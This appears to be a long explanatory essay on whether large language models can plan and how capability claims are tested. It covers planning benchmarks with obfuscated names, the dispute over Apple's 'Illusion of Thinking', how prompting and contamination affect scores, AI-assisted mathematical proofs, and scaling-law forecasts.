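Valmeekam and colleagues kept the claim that LLMs cannot plan, and moved o1 outside it. They called o1 a Large Reasoning Model (LRM), "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs". In their account, earlier models were approximate retrievers, while OpenAI seemed to have trained o1 as an approximate reasoner. They also argued that a complete evaluation of such models had to cover more than valid plans:

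- Cost. 100 problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview, against $1.80 with GPT-4, the most expensive ordinary LLM in their comparison. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.
- Guarantees. Fast Downward's answers are certain to be correct, and o1's are not.
- Unsolvable problems. The researchers made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal. o1-preview recognised 27 of them and wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. With random strings it recognised only 16%, and it also declared 11.5% of solvable problems impossible.

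#### Did the new category rescue the old claim?

There were good reasons to treat o1 separately. OpenAI presented it as a new kind of model and restarted its numbering at 1. Valmeekam and colleagues had blamed earlier failures on retrieval, so a model with different training could succeed without contradicting that explanation. They also reported o1's success prominently, including that it solved nearly all of their original test. Their distinction implied the prediction that LLMs without reasoning training would keep failing obfuscated problems.

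The earlier papers, however, had made their claim about "LLMs" without this exception. OpenAI kept the details of o1 secret, so Valmeekam and colleagues had to guess how it was built. They guessed that it was itself a modified LLM, probably GPT-4o, with an extra stage of reinforcement learning and a new procedure for using computation while it answers. They therefore distinguished o1 from ordinary LLMs without knowing what the difference was. Reinforcement learning alone cannot be the difference, since their description of ordinary LLMs includes models tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their treatment of training also looks uneven. Kambhampati had dismissed fine-tuning on planning problems as a way of turning planning into retrieval, but the group now described a model trained by another method as an approximate reasoner.

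The distinction was reasonable as a new, narrower claim. It could not save the broader one, which people had understood to cover whatever LLM came next. (Whether reasoning training counts as "scaling" raises a similar problem for forecasts.)

The additional criteria are not all equally relevant to the original question. Longer problems clearly are relevant, and the group had always meant to extend PlanBench beyond its first 600 problems. Recognising an impossible goal is also a planning skill, and OpenAI's launch of o1 had come with claims about it. Cost is less relevant, because nobody said in 2022 that a model had to be cheap to count as planning, even though conventional planners were already far cheaper than LLMs. Valmeekam and colleagues sensibly raise cost and guarantees as questions to settle before anyone deploys such a system, but a plan can be valid even if it is expensive and comes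 with no guarantee.

The group published a longer journal evaluation of o1 in 2025. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the group's work from 2022 to 2025 as showing that even larger models with better reasoning "cannot reliably plan". *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group found reasoning models markedly improved but still unreliable on larger and obfuscated problems. On these accounts, the objection had moved from whether such models can plan to how reliably they do it. That is a fair question about o1, but judging whether a later model plans "reliably" requires a specified success rate and set of problems.

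### Frontier models against competition planners

Corrêa and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to meeting the sceptics' demands. They took eight domains from the 2023 planning competition and generated 45 new problems in each, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen the solutions. Many were far larger than PlanBench's. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in the original PlanBench set. Each model received the rules and the problem in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked its plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem.

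Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, and the conventional planner Scorpion Maidu solved 234. DecStar, another competition winner, solved 227, LAMA, the usual baseline in earlier studies of LLMs, solved 204, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name with a random string. The table shows their results beside the Arizona group's. The two sets of problems differ greatly in difficulty, so the last column is a better comparison than the raw scores.

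| Model | Problems | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Second score as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 600 small Blocksworld | 210 | 0 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 600 small Blocksworld | 587 | 224 | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 360 from eight domains | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 360 from eight domains | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 360 from eight domains | 205 | 152 | 74% |
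| Gemini 3 Pro | 360 from eight domains | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 from eight domains | 245 | 231 | 94% |

By the standard the Arizona group proposed in 2023, this is strong evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro's success does not depend on familiar words. GPT-4.1, an ordinary LLM, scored zero, which supports the group's later distinction between ordinary LLMs and reasoning models. GPT-4.1 is only one model, but a high score would have counted against that distinction.

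A model might still recognise a familiar puzzle under the random strings. Corrêa and colleagues checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning for this and found that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile (robots painting a floor), Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never identified the other four domains. The change of names lowered the model's total by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the four domains it identified and from 141 to 134 in the four it didn't. If recognition explained its success, the total should have fallen much more in the unrecognised domains. The model may have learned useful methods from similar problems in training, as people do, but recalling a named puzzle does not explain these scores.

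Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu is less secure. It comes from two domains with repetitive solutions, Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches, 44 against 23) and Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts, 45 against 30). Scorpion Maidu leads 181 to 156 across the other six domains, including 31 to 16 on Rovers (coordinating planetary vehicles). Each problem was also attempted only once, which adds some noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport problems with random strings than with ordinary names, although the strings are very unlikely to have helped. The results support the title's claim that LLMs "rival" the best planners, but a different mix of domains could easily reverse the order.

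The LLMs also still needed much more computing power than the conventional planners. The planners typically took seconds on one processor core, while the LLMs ran on large clusters of specialised chips. With random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more reasoning, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

#### A newer model writes part of a planner

Three of the same researchers have since used a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a different role. In *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa et al., 2026), the model writes heuristics, which are functions that estimate how many steps remain to the goal. A standard search method, A*, uses the heuristic to decide where to look next. If the heuristic never overestimates, A* is certain to return a shortest plan.

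For a domain about a lift, the model's heuristic was

h = 2W + R + F,

where W is the number of passengers waiting, R the number riding, and F the number of other floors the lift still has to visit. Each waiting passenger must board and leave, each rider must leave, and each floor takes at least one move. With three people waiting, one riding and four floors to visit, any plan needs at least 6 + 1 + 4 = 11 steps. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote a proof for each heuristic in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The resulting system solved 281 of 900 competition problems optimally, against 221 for Scorpion, a leading conventional planner for this kind of task. On 270 problems from three domains that had never been public, it led by 67 to 51.

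A* finds the optimal plans, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol can find them itself. The arrangement resembles the division of labour that Kambhampati recommends, in which an LLM contributes ideas and a sound program guarantees the answer. The result also complicates his contrast between faked and principled reasoning. He asked whether a system could establish from first principles that its hunch was correct. GPT-5.6 Sol did that for its heuristics in all thirteen domains, though it could revise its proofs after Lean rejected them.

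### Why other tests report failure

The question was still open in 2026, when *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* called the planning capabilities of LLMs "contested". This is partly because tests with "planning" in their titles require quite different things.

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tests separate pieces of the reasoning that a conventional planner performs. Its 1,040 questions cover eight tasks, such as listing every action that is currently possible, predicting what an action will change, and naming an action that can never become possible. o1-preview scored 89% on predicting changes and 80% on choosing a next step towards the goal, but 44% on listing the possible actions and 12% on naming one that can never become possible. Kokel and colleagues conclude that even the best models they tested have a "very long way to go before they can reliably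 plan".

Their scoring gives a list of possible actions no credit if it has one omission or one extra item. This strictness makes sense for a component of a planner, since an omission could make the planner miss the only solution. With partial credit, o1-preview's 44% would have been 57%. The researchers also limited most models to 1,000 tokens per answer, and GPT OSS, a pair of open models from OpenAI, to 4,000. That may have hurt reasoning models, which often write far more before they answer.

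These component scores may reveal little about whether a model can write whole plans. DeepSeek-R1 scored 5% at listing every possible action on ACPBench Hard, yet it solved 157 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 problems. To write a valid plan, a model needs to find only one useful action at each step. ACPBench Hard is therefore good evidence about whether an LLM could replace parts of a conventional planner, but weaker evidence about whether it can produce a plan in its own way.

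Huang and colleagues used the same questions to ask whether planning is one ability at all. They tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters and compared several statistical descriptions of the answers. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from a model with two abilities, in which the chance of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's levels of the two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ turns each difference into a probability. Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. For example, a 90% chance on the first and a 20% chance on the second give 18% overall. The first ability concerns which actions are possible and what they do, and it improved with model size and written reasoning. The second concerns what can ever be reached and what every solution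 must pass through, and it hardly improved.

That pattern may not extend to larger models. Kokel and colleagues found that o1-preview scored about twice as high as GPT-4o at identifying facts that can never become true (66% against 32%) and facts that must become true at some point in every solution (56% against 29%). The comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that the second ability is not fixed.

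#### A sliding puzzle without tools

The 8-puzzle is a 3-by-3 grid with eight numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models on 50 random puzzles and barred them from running code, since a short search program would solve the puzzle for them. The best model, GPT-5-Thinking, solved 8% from the rules alone and 30% when the prompt included worked examples of a simple search. It solved 68% when given feedback on its errors, the length of the shortest solution and up to three more attempts. These successes took an average of 24 minutes.

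Schepanowski and Ling then made the task seem easier. At each turn they gave the model the current board, a list of legal moves and its previous move, and asked only for the next one. No model solved any of the puzzles, and every GPT-5-Thinking run ended when the model returned to an earlier position. Schepanowski and Ling see this as evidence that models plan poorly even when they don't have to work out which moves are legal. But a model that sees only its last move has no record of the boards it visited before that, and it must work out a new route at every turn. A model that found a shortest solution each time would never return to an earlier position, so the result shows that GPT-5-Thinking couldn't reliably find one. It doesn't show that the model can't write out a complete solution, because it did so for 30% of the puzzles.

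Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found a similar gap between writing a plan and acting. They described 50 problems in ordinary language, ten of them impossible, and tested four models with various prompts and agent designs. The best combination solved 78% of the solvable problems when it wrote a complete plan. When agents acted one step at a time, and a single illegal action ended the attempt, the best managed 40%. The researchers proved that acting is never the harder task if the agent has enough steps, because it can request the full description, write a plan and then carry it out. But the agents mostly acted without checking the current state. Systems recognised the impossible problems in under 10% of attempts, compared with 27% for o1-preview on Blocksworld two years earlier. The two figures come from different models and problems, however, and the later study included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite,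 a small model well behind the leading ones.

### Which versions of "cannot plan" were refuted?

The claim that no LLM can write valid plans for new problems without help is false, if "LLM" includes reasoning models. So is the claim that success always collapses when the names in a problem change. Both were falsifiable, and a test much like the one the sceptics designed refuted them. A defender can still argue that Gemini 3.1 Pro depends on having seen problems with a similar structure, even if the words were different. If so, it should score poorly on domains with new rules as well as new names. The three unpublished domains in LeanPlan would be suitable for testing this, provided that the model had to write the plans itself.

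The narrower claim about LLMs without reasoning training has held up better. GPT-4.1 produced 20 valid plans, which contradicts a literal "cannot", but it solved none of the obfuscated problems, which fits the view that such models rely on familiar words. A single LLM without reasoning training that did well on the obfuscated problems would refute that view.

Whether "LLMs cannot plan reliably" is true depends on the success rate required and the problems tested. If "reliably" means solving at least 95% of problems with three to five blocks, o1-preview refuted the claim in 2024. If it means solving at least 90% of the 360 newer problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro falls short at 68%, but so does the best conventional planner at 65%. Claims that LLMs cannot find optimal plans or recognise impossible goals are just as testable once a threshold is set, and the evidence so far supports the sceptics more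 on those claims.

These experiments could not have refuted some versions of the claim. No number of successes can give an LLM the guarantee that Fast Downward has, because a guarantee requires a proof about the method. Valid plans also cannot refute the claim that LLMs lack "principled reasoning" if its defenders treat every skill gained in training as retrieval. Kambhampati's original use of obfuscation avoided this problem because he specified a result that would count against him. Anyone who now thinks that test is too easy would need to specify another before the next model is tested.

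## What does passing or failing a test show about an ability?

A test score records how a model did on certain problems under certain conditions, but a capability claim also covers untested problems and conditions. A model may fail at something it can do because the prompt was poor, or pass at something it can't do because the answers were in its training data. Whether a score supports the claim also depends on what "can" means, which researchers define in at least three ways.

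### Three definitions of a capability

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) discusses two definitions of a capability. One defines it as reliable success over a stated domain of problems, and the other as the presence of a particular computation inside the model.

The domain definition needs a threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a model as capable of a task only if its probability of success exceeds a set minimum, which excludes lucky guesses. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for a consistent pattern across groups of similar problems, because a single failure may come from ambiguous wording or a scoring program that misread the answer.

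In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose a third definition: a model can do something if there are conditions under which it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried". They adapt this from philosophical work on human abilities. Their example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He still has this ability even if he gets one wrong because he is distracted or the light is bad.

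Harding and Sharadin do not assume that a model has a will. An output counts as an attempt at a task if being directed at that task is the best explanation of it. They suggest checking this by changing the input in two ways:

- A change that matters to the task should change the output. If the question is "What is 23 + 34?", replacing 23 with 24 should produce a different answer.
- A change that doesn't matter should leave the output alone. "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should still produce 57.

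Suppose a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The model prints 57, which is correct, but it would also print 57 for 24 + 34, so the output isn't an attempt at addition. A model can also attempt the addition and get it wrong.

Testers using this definition discard outputs that are not attempts and calculate the success rate on the rest. This is fair to a model that refuses to answer, but it can inflate the score. If a model gets 60 sums right out of 100 and the tester dismisses 30 of the 40 errors as non-attempts, its score rises from 60% to 86%. Harding and Sharadin therefore want testers to register the check in advance, and to distrust results when few attempts remain. They also concede that the check doesn't suit every task, such as translation, where almost any change to the input matters.

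The three definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose model A has memorised the answers to all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers and can add nothing else. Model B contains a working procedure for addition, but gets only 40% of these sums right with the usual prompt, compared with 95% when the prompt includes worked examples.

| Definition of "can add two-digit numbers" | Model A | Model B |
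|---|---|---|
| Reliable success under the usual prompt | Yes | No |
| A procedure for addition inside the model | No | Yes |
| Reliable success when it "tries", under some conditions | Yes | Yes |

Harding and Sharadin accept the last verdict on model A. They say that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, it would be fair to say he could detect forgeries. But if the domain included three-digit numbers, model A would fail under all three definitions.

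### When is "it was prompted badly" a fair objection?

Elicitation, the search for conditions that bring out a model's best performance, often makes a large difference to test results. Harding and Sharadin cite gains from putting worked examples in the prompt, asking for intermediate steps, and changing how the software selects each word from the model's predictions. "Jailbreak" prompts get models to answer questions they normally refuse, so a refusal is poor evidence of inability. A low score can also come from a fault in the scoring. After an update, GPT-4 scored worse on a coding task only because it formatted its code in a new way that the scoring program couldn't handle.

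The objection can be raised after every failure unless someone limits the conditions. Harding and Sharadin's definition has this weakness, because it requires only that some suitable conditions exist. Under their procedure, a tester tries several sets of conditions and concludes that the model lacks the ability if none works, but someone can always propose another set. They also offer a narrower kind of claim, about what a model can do where people will actually use it. A customer of a commercial chatbot, for example, can change the prompt but not the software around the model. The tester and the model's defenders can then agree on a list of prompts and a budget for finding better ones, and treat any failure within those limits as real.

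Interpreting a test result also requires deciding what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin treat the neural network as the model and the software around it as part of the test conditions. But when that software links many calls to the network in complex ways, they think the whole arrangement is better regarded as a new model. If that new model succeeds, its success doesn't show that the original model could have done the task in a single answer.

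### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models break down on puzzles once the puzzles become large enough. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles because they could increase the difficulty without changing the rules, and because a program could check every move. There were four:

- Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.
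- Checker Jumping. Two rows of n checkers swap places by sliding and jumping along a line, in (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing. Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World. The player rearranges stacks of blocks, as in the planning tests described earlier.

Models had to write out the full list of moves without tools, and most could produce up to 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size. Ordinary LLMs did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. As puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their token limit. Giving them the solution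 method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of LLMs, argued in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the result supported his view that even reasoning models could not reason reliably on problems unlike those in their training data. The programmer Simon Willison thought the test was a more thorough version of the many trick questions that expose failings in LLMs, with puzzles so long that the models run out of tokens.

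#### Impossible puzzles and long answers

The best-known reply came from Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, who credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen pointed out that Shojaee and colleagues had counted models as failing River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted the test to fewer than six pairs, which was necessary. Their finding still stands, because they report that the models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

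Lawsen also argued that models were running out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a 15-disk solution needs roughly 330,000 tokens, and a 64,000-token limit allows at most 12 disks. Failing on a larger puzzle doesn't show whether a model can reason, and Shojaee and colleagues also dropped those sizes. But most of the models' accuracy had collapsed before 9 disks, where the list of moves needs only a few thousand tokens.

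An earlier version of Lawsen's reply had put the limit at 6 or 7 disks, which would have explained the collapse. It assumed that models wrote out the complete list of moves again at every step, but readers pointed out that they don't. Lawsen kept his conclusion but changed the explanation to models stopping early because they misjudge how much room they have. In support, he cited a model's output that gave "to avoid making this too long" as the reason for stopping.

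This second explanation can be tested, because if models merely stop early, their lists should be correct up to the point where they stop. Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically around move 40 or 50 of 255 with 8 disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with 10. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a tester should discard an answer that stops deliberately, because it isn't an attempt at the full list, but a list with an illegal move early on is a failed attempt.

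Lawsen raised a third possibility, that small errors add up. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets T tokens right with probability pᵀ, assuming that errors are independent and it never corrects them. Even 99.99% accuracy per token gives only a 37% chance of getting 10,000 tokens right. A tiny weakness could therefore look like a collapse, but this explanation doesn't fit the Tower of Hanoi results well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with 5 disks, which take 31 moves. If it solved 95% of those puzzles, the same error rate per move should have let it solve about 66% of the 8-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves (0.95 raised to the power 255/31). But its accuracy had already collapsed at 8 disks. Either errors became more frequent in larger puzzles or the model approached them differently.

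#### Writing a program instead of the moves

Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reported very high accuracy, but from only a few trials. He concluded that the models' reasoning was intact and that the original test had measured "typing".

Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding it. They compare their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, although software could do it instantly. The two sides were testing different abilities, either of which could be called "reasoning". Lawsen showed that the models could produce a correct general method, from memory or otherwise, while Shojaee and colleagues showed that they could not reliably carry one out over hundreds of steps.

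#### What later tests found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still began to fail at around 8 disks. Pairs of models that took turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no Tower of Hanoi answer reached the 30,000-token limit, so space was not the main constraint there either.

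In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled as many as 100 pairs with a boat for four when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. A boat for four makes the puzzle much easier, however many pairs there are, so the number of pairs overstates the difficulty. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three. The model also had little trouble with a boat for two, including the three-pair puzzle that most of the models Apple tested had failed. Even in 2025, then, that failure wasn't common to all reasoning models.

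*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a complete solution with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves. The researchers split the task into tiny steps, called an LLM separately for each step, and chose among several answers by vote. This shows that a system built on LLMs can solve a long puzzle. It doesn't refute Apple's result, because the surrounding software divided up the task and kept track of it, which the original test had left to the model.

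*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) examined more closely where the errors occur. The prompt gave the solution strategy and asked for one move at a time and the resulting board. OpenAI's o4-mini failed at Checker Jumping beyond 11 checkers a side because it repeatedly got a few particular steps wrong. Voting couldn't fix this because most votes were for the same wrong answer. Pushkin and Abbé then had models predict several moves ahead from overlapping starting points and compared the predictions. With this method, the newer GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 17 checkers a side, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs.

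Most of o4-mini's errors in Checker Jumping came from copying the board. It would choose a legal move but then leave out one checker from a long row of identical ones. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might prevent this, which makes their explanation useful because anyone can test it. In Tower of Hanoi, however, o4-mini mostly chose the wrong move, even though the prompt contained the strategy. So the idea that models can plan but make slips in writing the plan down could explain most of o4-mini's errors in Checker Jumping, but not in Tower of Hanoi.

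Apple's narrower claim has held up. Reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long Tower of Hanoi solutions in one answer, and lack of space doesn't explain the failures. The broader claim about "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning" went well beyond the evidence from four puzzles and a handful of models, and Shojaee and colleagues never specified what a model would have to do to prove it wrong.

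### What can a success hide?

A high score can be misleading if the test questions, or close variants of them, were in the training data, a problem known as contamination. Harding and Sharadin cite a study that found GPT-4 had memorised most of a well-known set of questions about cause and effect. Its score on those questions was therefore weak evidence of causal reasoning.

Outsiders often can't inspect a model's training data, but they can compare its scores on old and new tests. Shojaee and colleagues did this with AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reasoning models had a bigger lead over ordinary LLMs on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones. Human contestants scored higher in 2025, but the models scored lower, which suggests that the 2024 questions, or their answers, had been in the training data. This isn't proof, because the 2025 questions could have been easier for people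 but harder for models, which would give reasoning more chance to help.

A model can also pass a test by using shortcuts. BERT, an early language model from Google, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Harding and Sharadin describe how researchers traced much of this success to three simple rules, one of which was to answer yes whenever the two sentences shared enough words. "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" share every word, but neither follows from the other. BERT's scores fell on examples written so that the rules gave the wrong answer.

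A test can avoid both problems and still lack construct validity, meaning it doesn't measure the ability it is named after. If Kevin sorts vases from the Yuan dynasty correctly, this is evidence that he can sort Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough. The same test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. A test on reviews of all kinds of film, for example, is less informative for a company that wants to classify reviews of romantic comedies.

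Differences in computing time also make models harder to compare. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a reasoning model's high score may reflect its larger budget for writing out steps. Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary LLMs scored nearly as well as reasoning models on MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems, when they could use the same number of tokens on repeated attempts and only one attempt had to succeed. Once every leading model scores close to perfect, the scores no longer distinguish them, but *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) finds that transcripts of the attempts still contain information about which model is more capable.

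### How the evaluator's assumptions change the result

Even a clean set of answers doesn't determine how much ability a model has. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that every score depends on a theory of what capability is, a theory that evaluators rarely state. Most benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers, which treats every question as equally informative and assumes that errors are random and cancel out.

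Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, takes the difficulty of each question into account. In a simple version, the probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ − b),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a model answers 73% of questions correctly. If their difficulty is 0, its estimated ability is 1, because σ(1) ≈ 0.73. If their difficulty is 2, its ability is 3.

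Other theories divide ability into separate skills. A question such as 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction, so a wrong answer could mean that either skill is missing. The evaluator has to decide in advance which skills each question needs.

Jo and Wilson applied four such theories to the same seven open models on eight tasks, using several wordings of each question. One Qwen model was as accurate at picking out words that belong to a category as it was at recognising sarcasm. Item response theory gave it a higher ability estimate on the category task because those questions were harder.

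The two theories based on skills gave the models different scores for social reasoning from the same answers. The models did badly at recommending films, and under one theory only weak social reasoning could explain this. The other theory included an additional skill, knowledge of the world, which could explain part of the poor performance, so its scores for social reasoning were markedly higher. A claim that one of these models "lacks social reasoning" would therefore have depended partly on which skills the evaluator had put in the diagram.

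Jo and Wilson got mostly the same overall ranking of the models whether they used average accuracy or item response theory, so scores aren't arbitrary. Their experiment used small models and only one set of assumptions about which skills each task needs, so it shows that the choice of scoring method can matter but not how often it does. The choice seems to matter more for claims about a named ability, such as "reasoning" or "planning", than for claims that one model is better than another.

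Jo and Wilson also explain why a larger benchmark may not help. Changes in wording, context or settings can shift a model's answers in a consistent direction. If the same team writes every question in the same style, and that style lowers a model's accuracy by five points, then even ten thousand questions will give a precise score that is about five points too low. Rewording each question several times helps, though nobody knows the full range of wordings that people would naturally use.

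### Can anyone refute a claim of AI discovery?

Published discoveries seem to avoid many of these problems, because a model can't have memorised the answer to a question that nobody had answered. Mossel disputes this, as described earlier. He questions the new science less than the conclusion that the model reasoned its way to it. He wants researchers to publish the data, the model, the transcript and a tool for searching the data. If the model carries summaries from one chat to the next, he also wants them to publish the context of all the chats involved.

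Mossel wrote shortly before a year of major AI results in mathematics, and those results test his argument. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's model. The proof was written in Lean, so a computer could check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

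#### Was it new?

Mossel worries that a "discovery" may already be in the training data. This is hardly credible for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had been looking for a proof for 167 years and a correct one would have been famous. The worry is more reasonable for obscure problems, where an old paper may have gone unnoticed. Even then, the claim that a result is new can be falsified without access to the training data, by finding an earlier proof.

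#### Could anyone repeat it?

Mossel doubts that others can reproduce a result, because developers keep updating their models. People can recheck a Lean proof without the model, but they would need it to test whether it can produce such proofs regularly. His objection still applies to that test, particularly when the model is unreleased.

A second company's success can partly make up for this. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that one of its models had found the core of a refutation ten days before OpenAI released its result. The two results are good evidence that the ability isn't limited to one model or one lucky run, although they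 don't show how often either model would succeed.

#### Who did the work?

A checked proof doesn't show which ideas came from a person. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore strong evidence of what a mathematician and Claude can do together, but weaker evidence that Claude could have done it alone. As Mossel says, a full transcript would help settle whether it could.

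Other results leave less doubt. Anthropic says its model found the core 3-SAT algorithm with no human input. People chose the problem, but choosing a famous open problem reveals very little about how to solve it.

#### How many attempts failed?

Mossel's last complaint is that researchers publish successes and leave out failures. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 partly addressed this. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz (October 2026) adds in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

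That is a rate of about 9%, which readers couldn't have calculated from the 372 successes alone. The rate depends on which problems OpenAI chose and combines full solutions with partial progress, so it is not a general success rate for mathematics. The manuscripts also vary in how easy they are to verify. OpenAI withdrew three within a day over a sign error, and about 45% have computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

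Mossel also asks what the same researchers would have achieved with the same resources but no AI. OpenAI's figures can't show this, but they make it possible to state a falsifiable claim, for example that the same model, given one prompt per problem, will fully solve at least 5% of a new list of open problems chosen by outside mathematicians.

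## Can a prediction about what scaling will produce be refuted?

Testers can examine a model that exists, but forecasts of AGI are mostly about models that nobody has trained yet. Many forecasters rely on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI systems gain abilities as developers use more computation to train them. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin split it into a weak version about prediction error and a strong version about new abilities. They argue that evidence could refute the weak version but not the strong one, which is what matters for AGI.

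### The weak hypothesis

The weak version is about pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it wasn't trained on. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives 0. Researchers average these losses over the whole text, and the average is also called log-perplexity.

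According to the weak hypothesis, loss falls as a power law of the computation used in training:

L = a × C^(−k)

L is the loss, C is the computation, and a and k are constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite values of k from 0.07 to 0.35, depending on the task. At 0.07, ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 15%, and at 0.35, by about 55%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by the same percentage, so the loss keeps falling, but each step takes ten times as much computation as the last.

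Suppose k is 0.1 and a small model has a loss of 4.00. Three successive tenfold increases in computation should bring the loss to 3.18, 2.52 and 2.00. If the third gives 2.50 instead, the curve has flattened and the law has failed, at least for that training method at that size. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin note that sceptics often expect such flattening soon.

Flattening is harder to judge in practice, because many researchers add a constant to the formula:

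L = E + a × C^(−k)

E is the loss that would remain however much computation a developer used, since text is partly unpredictable. For example, no model can be sure what name a novelist will give the next character. Because of E, the curve should eventually level off, and someone who estimates E only after seeing the curve flatten can choose a value that hides part of a failed prediction. A developer can prevent this by estimating all three constants from small models and publishing a predicted loss for the large one, with a margin of error, before training ends. OpenAI did much of this with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company accurately predicted the final loss from models trained by the same method with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

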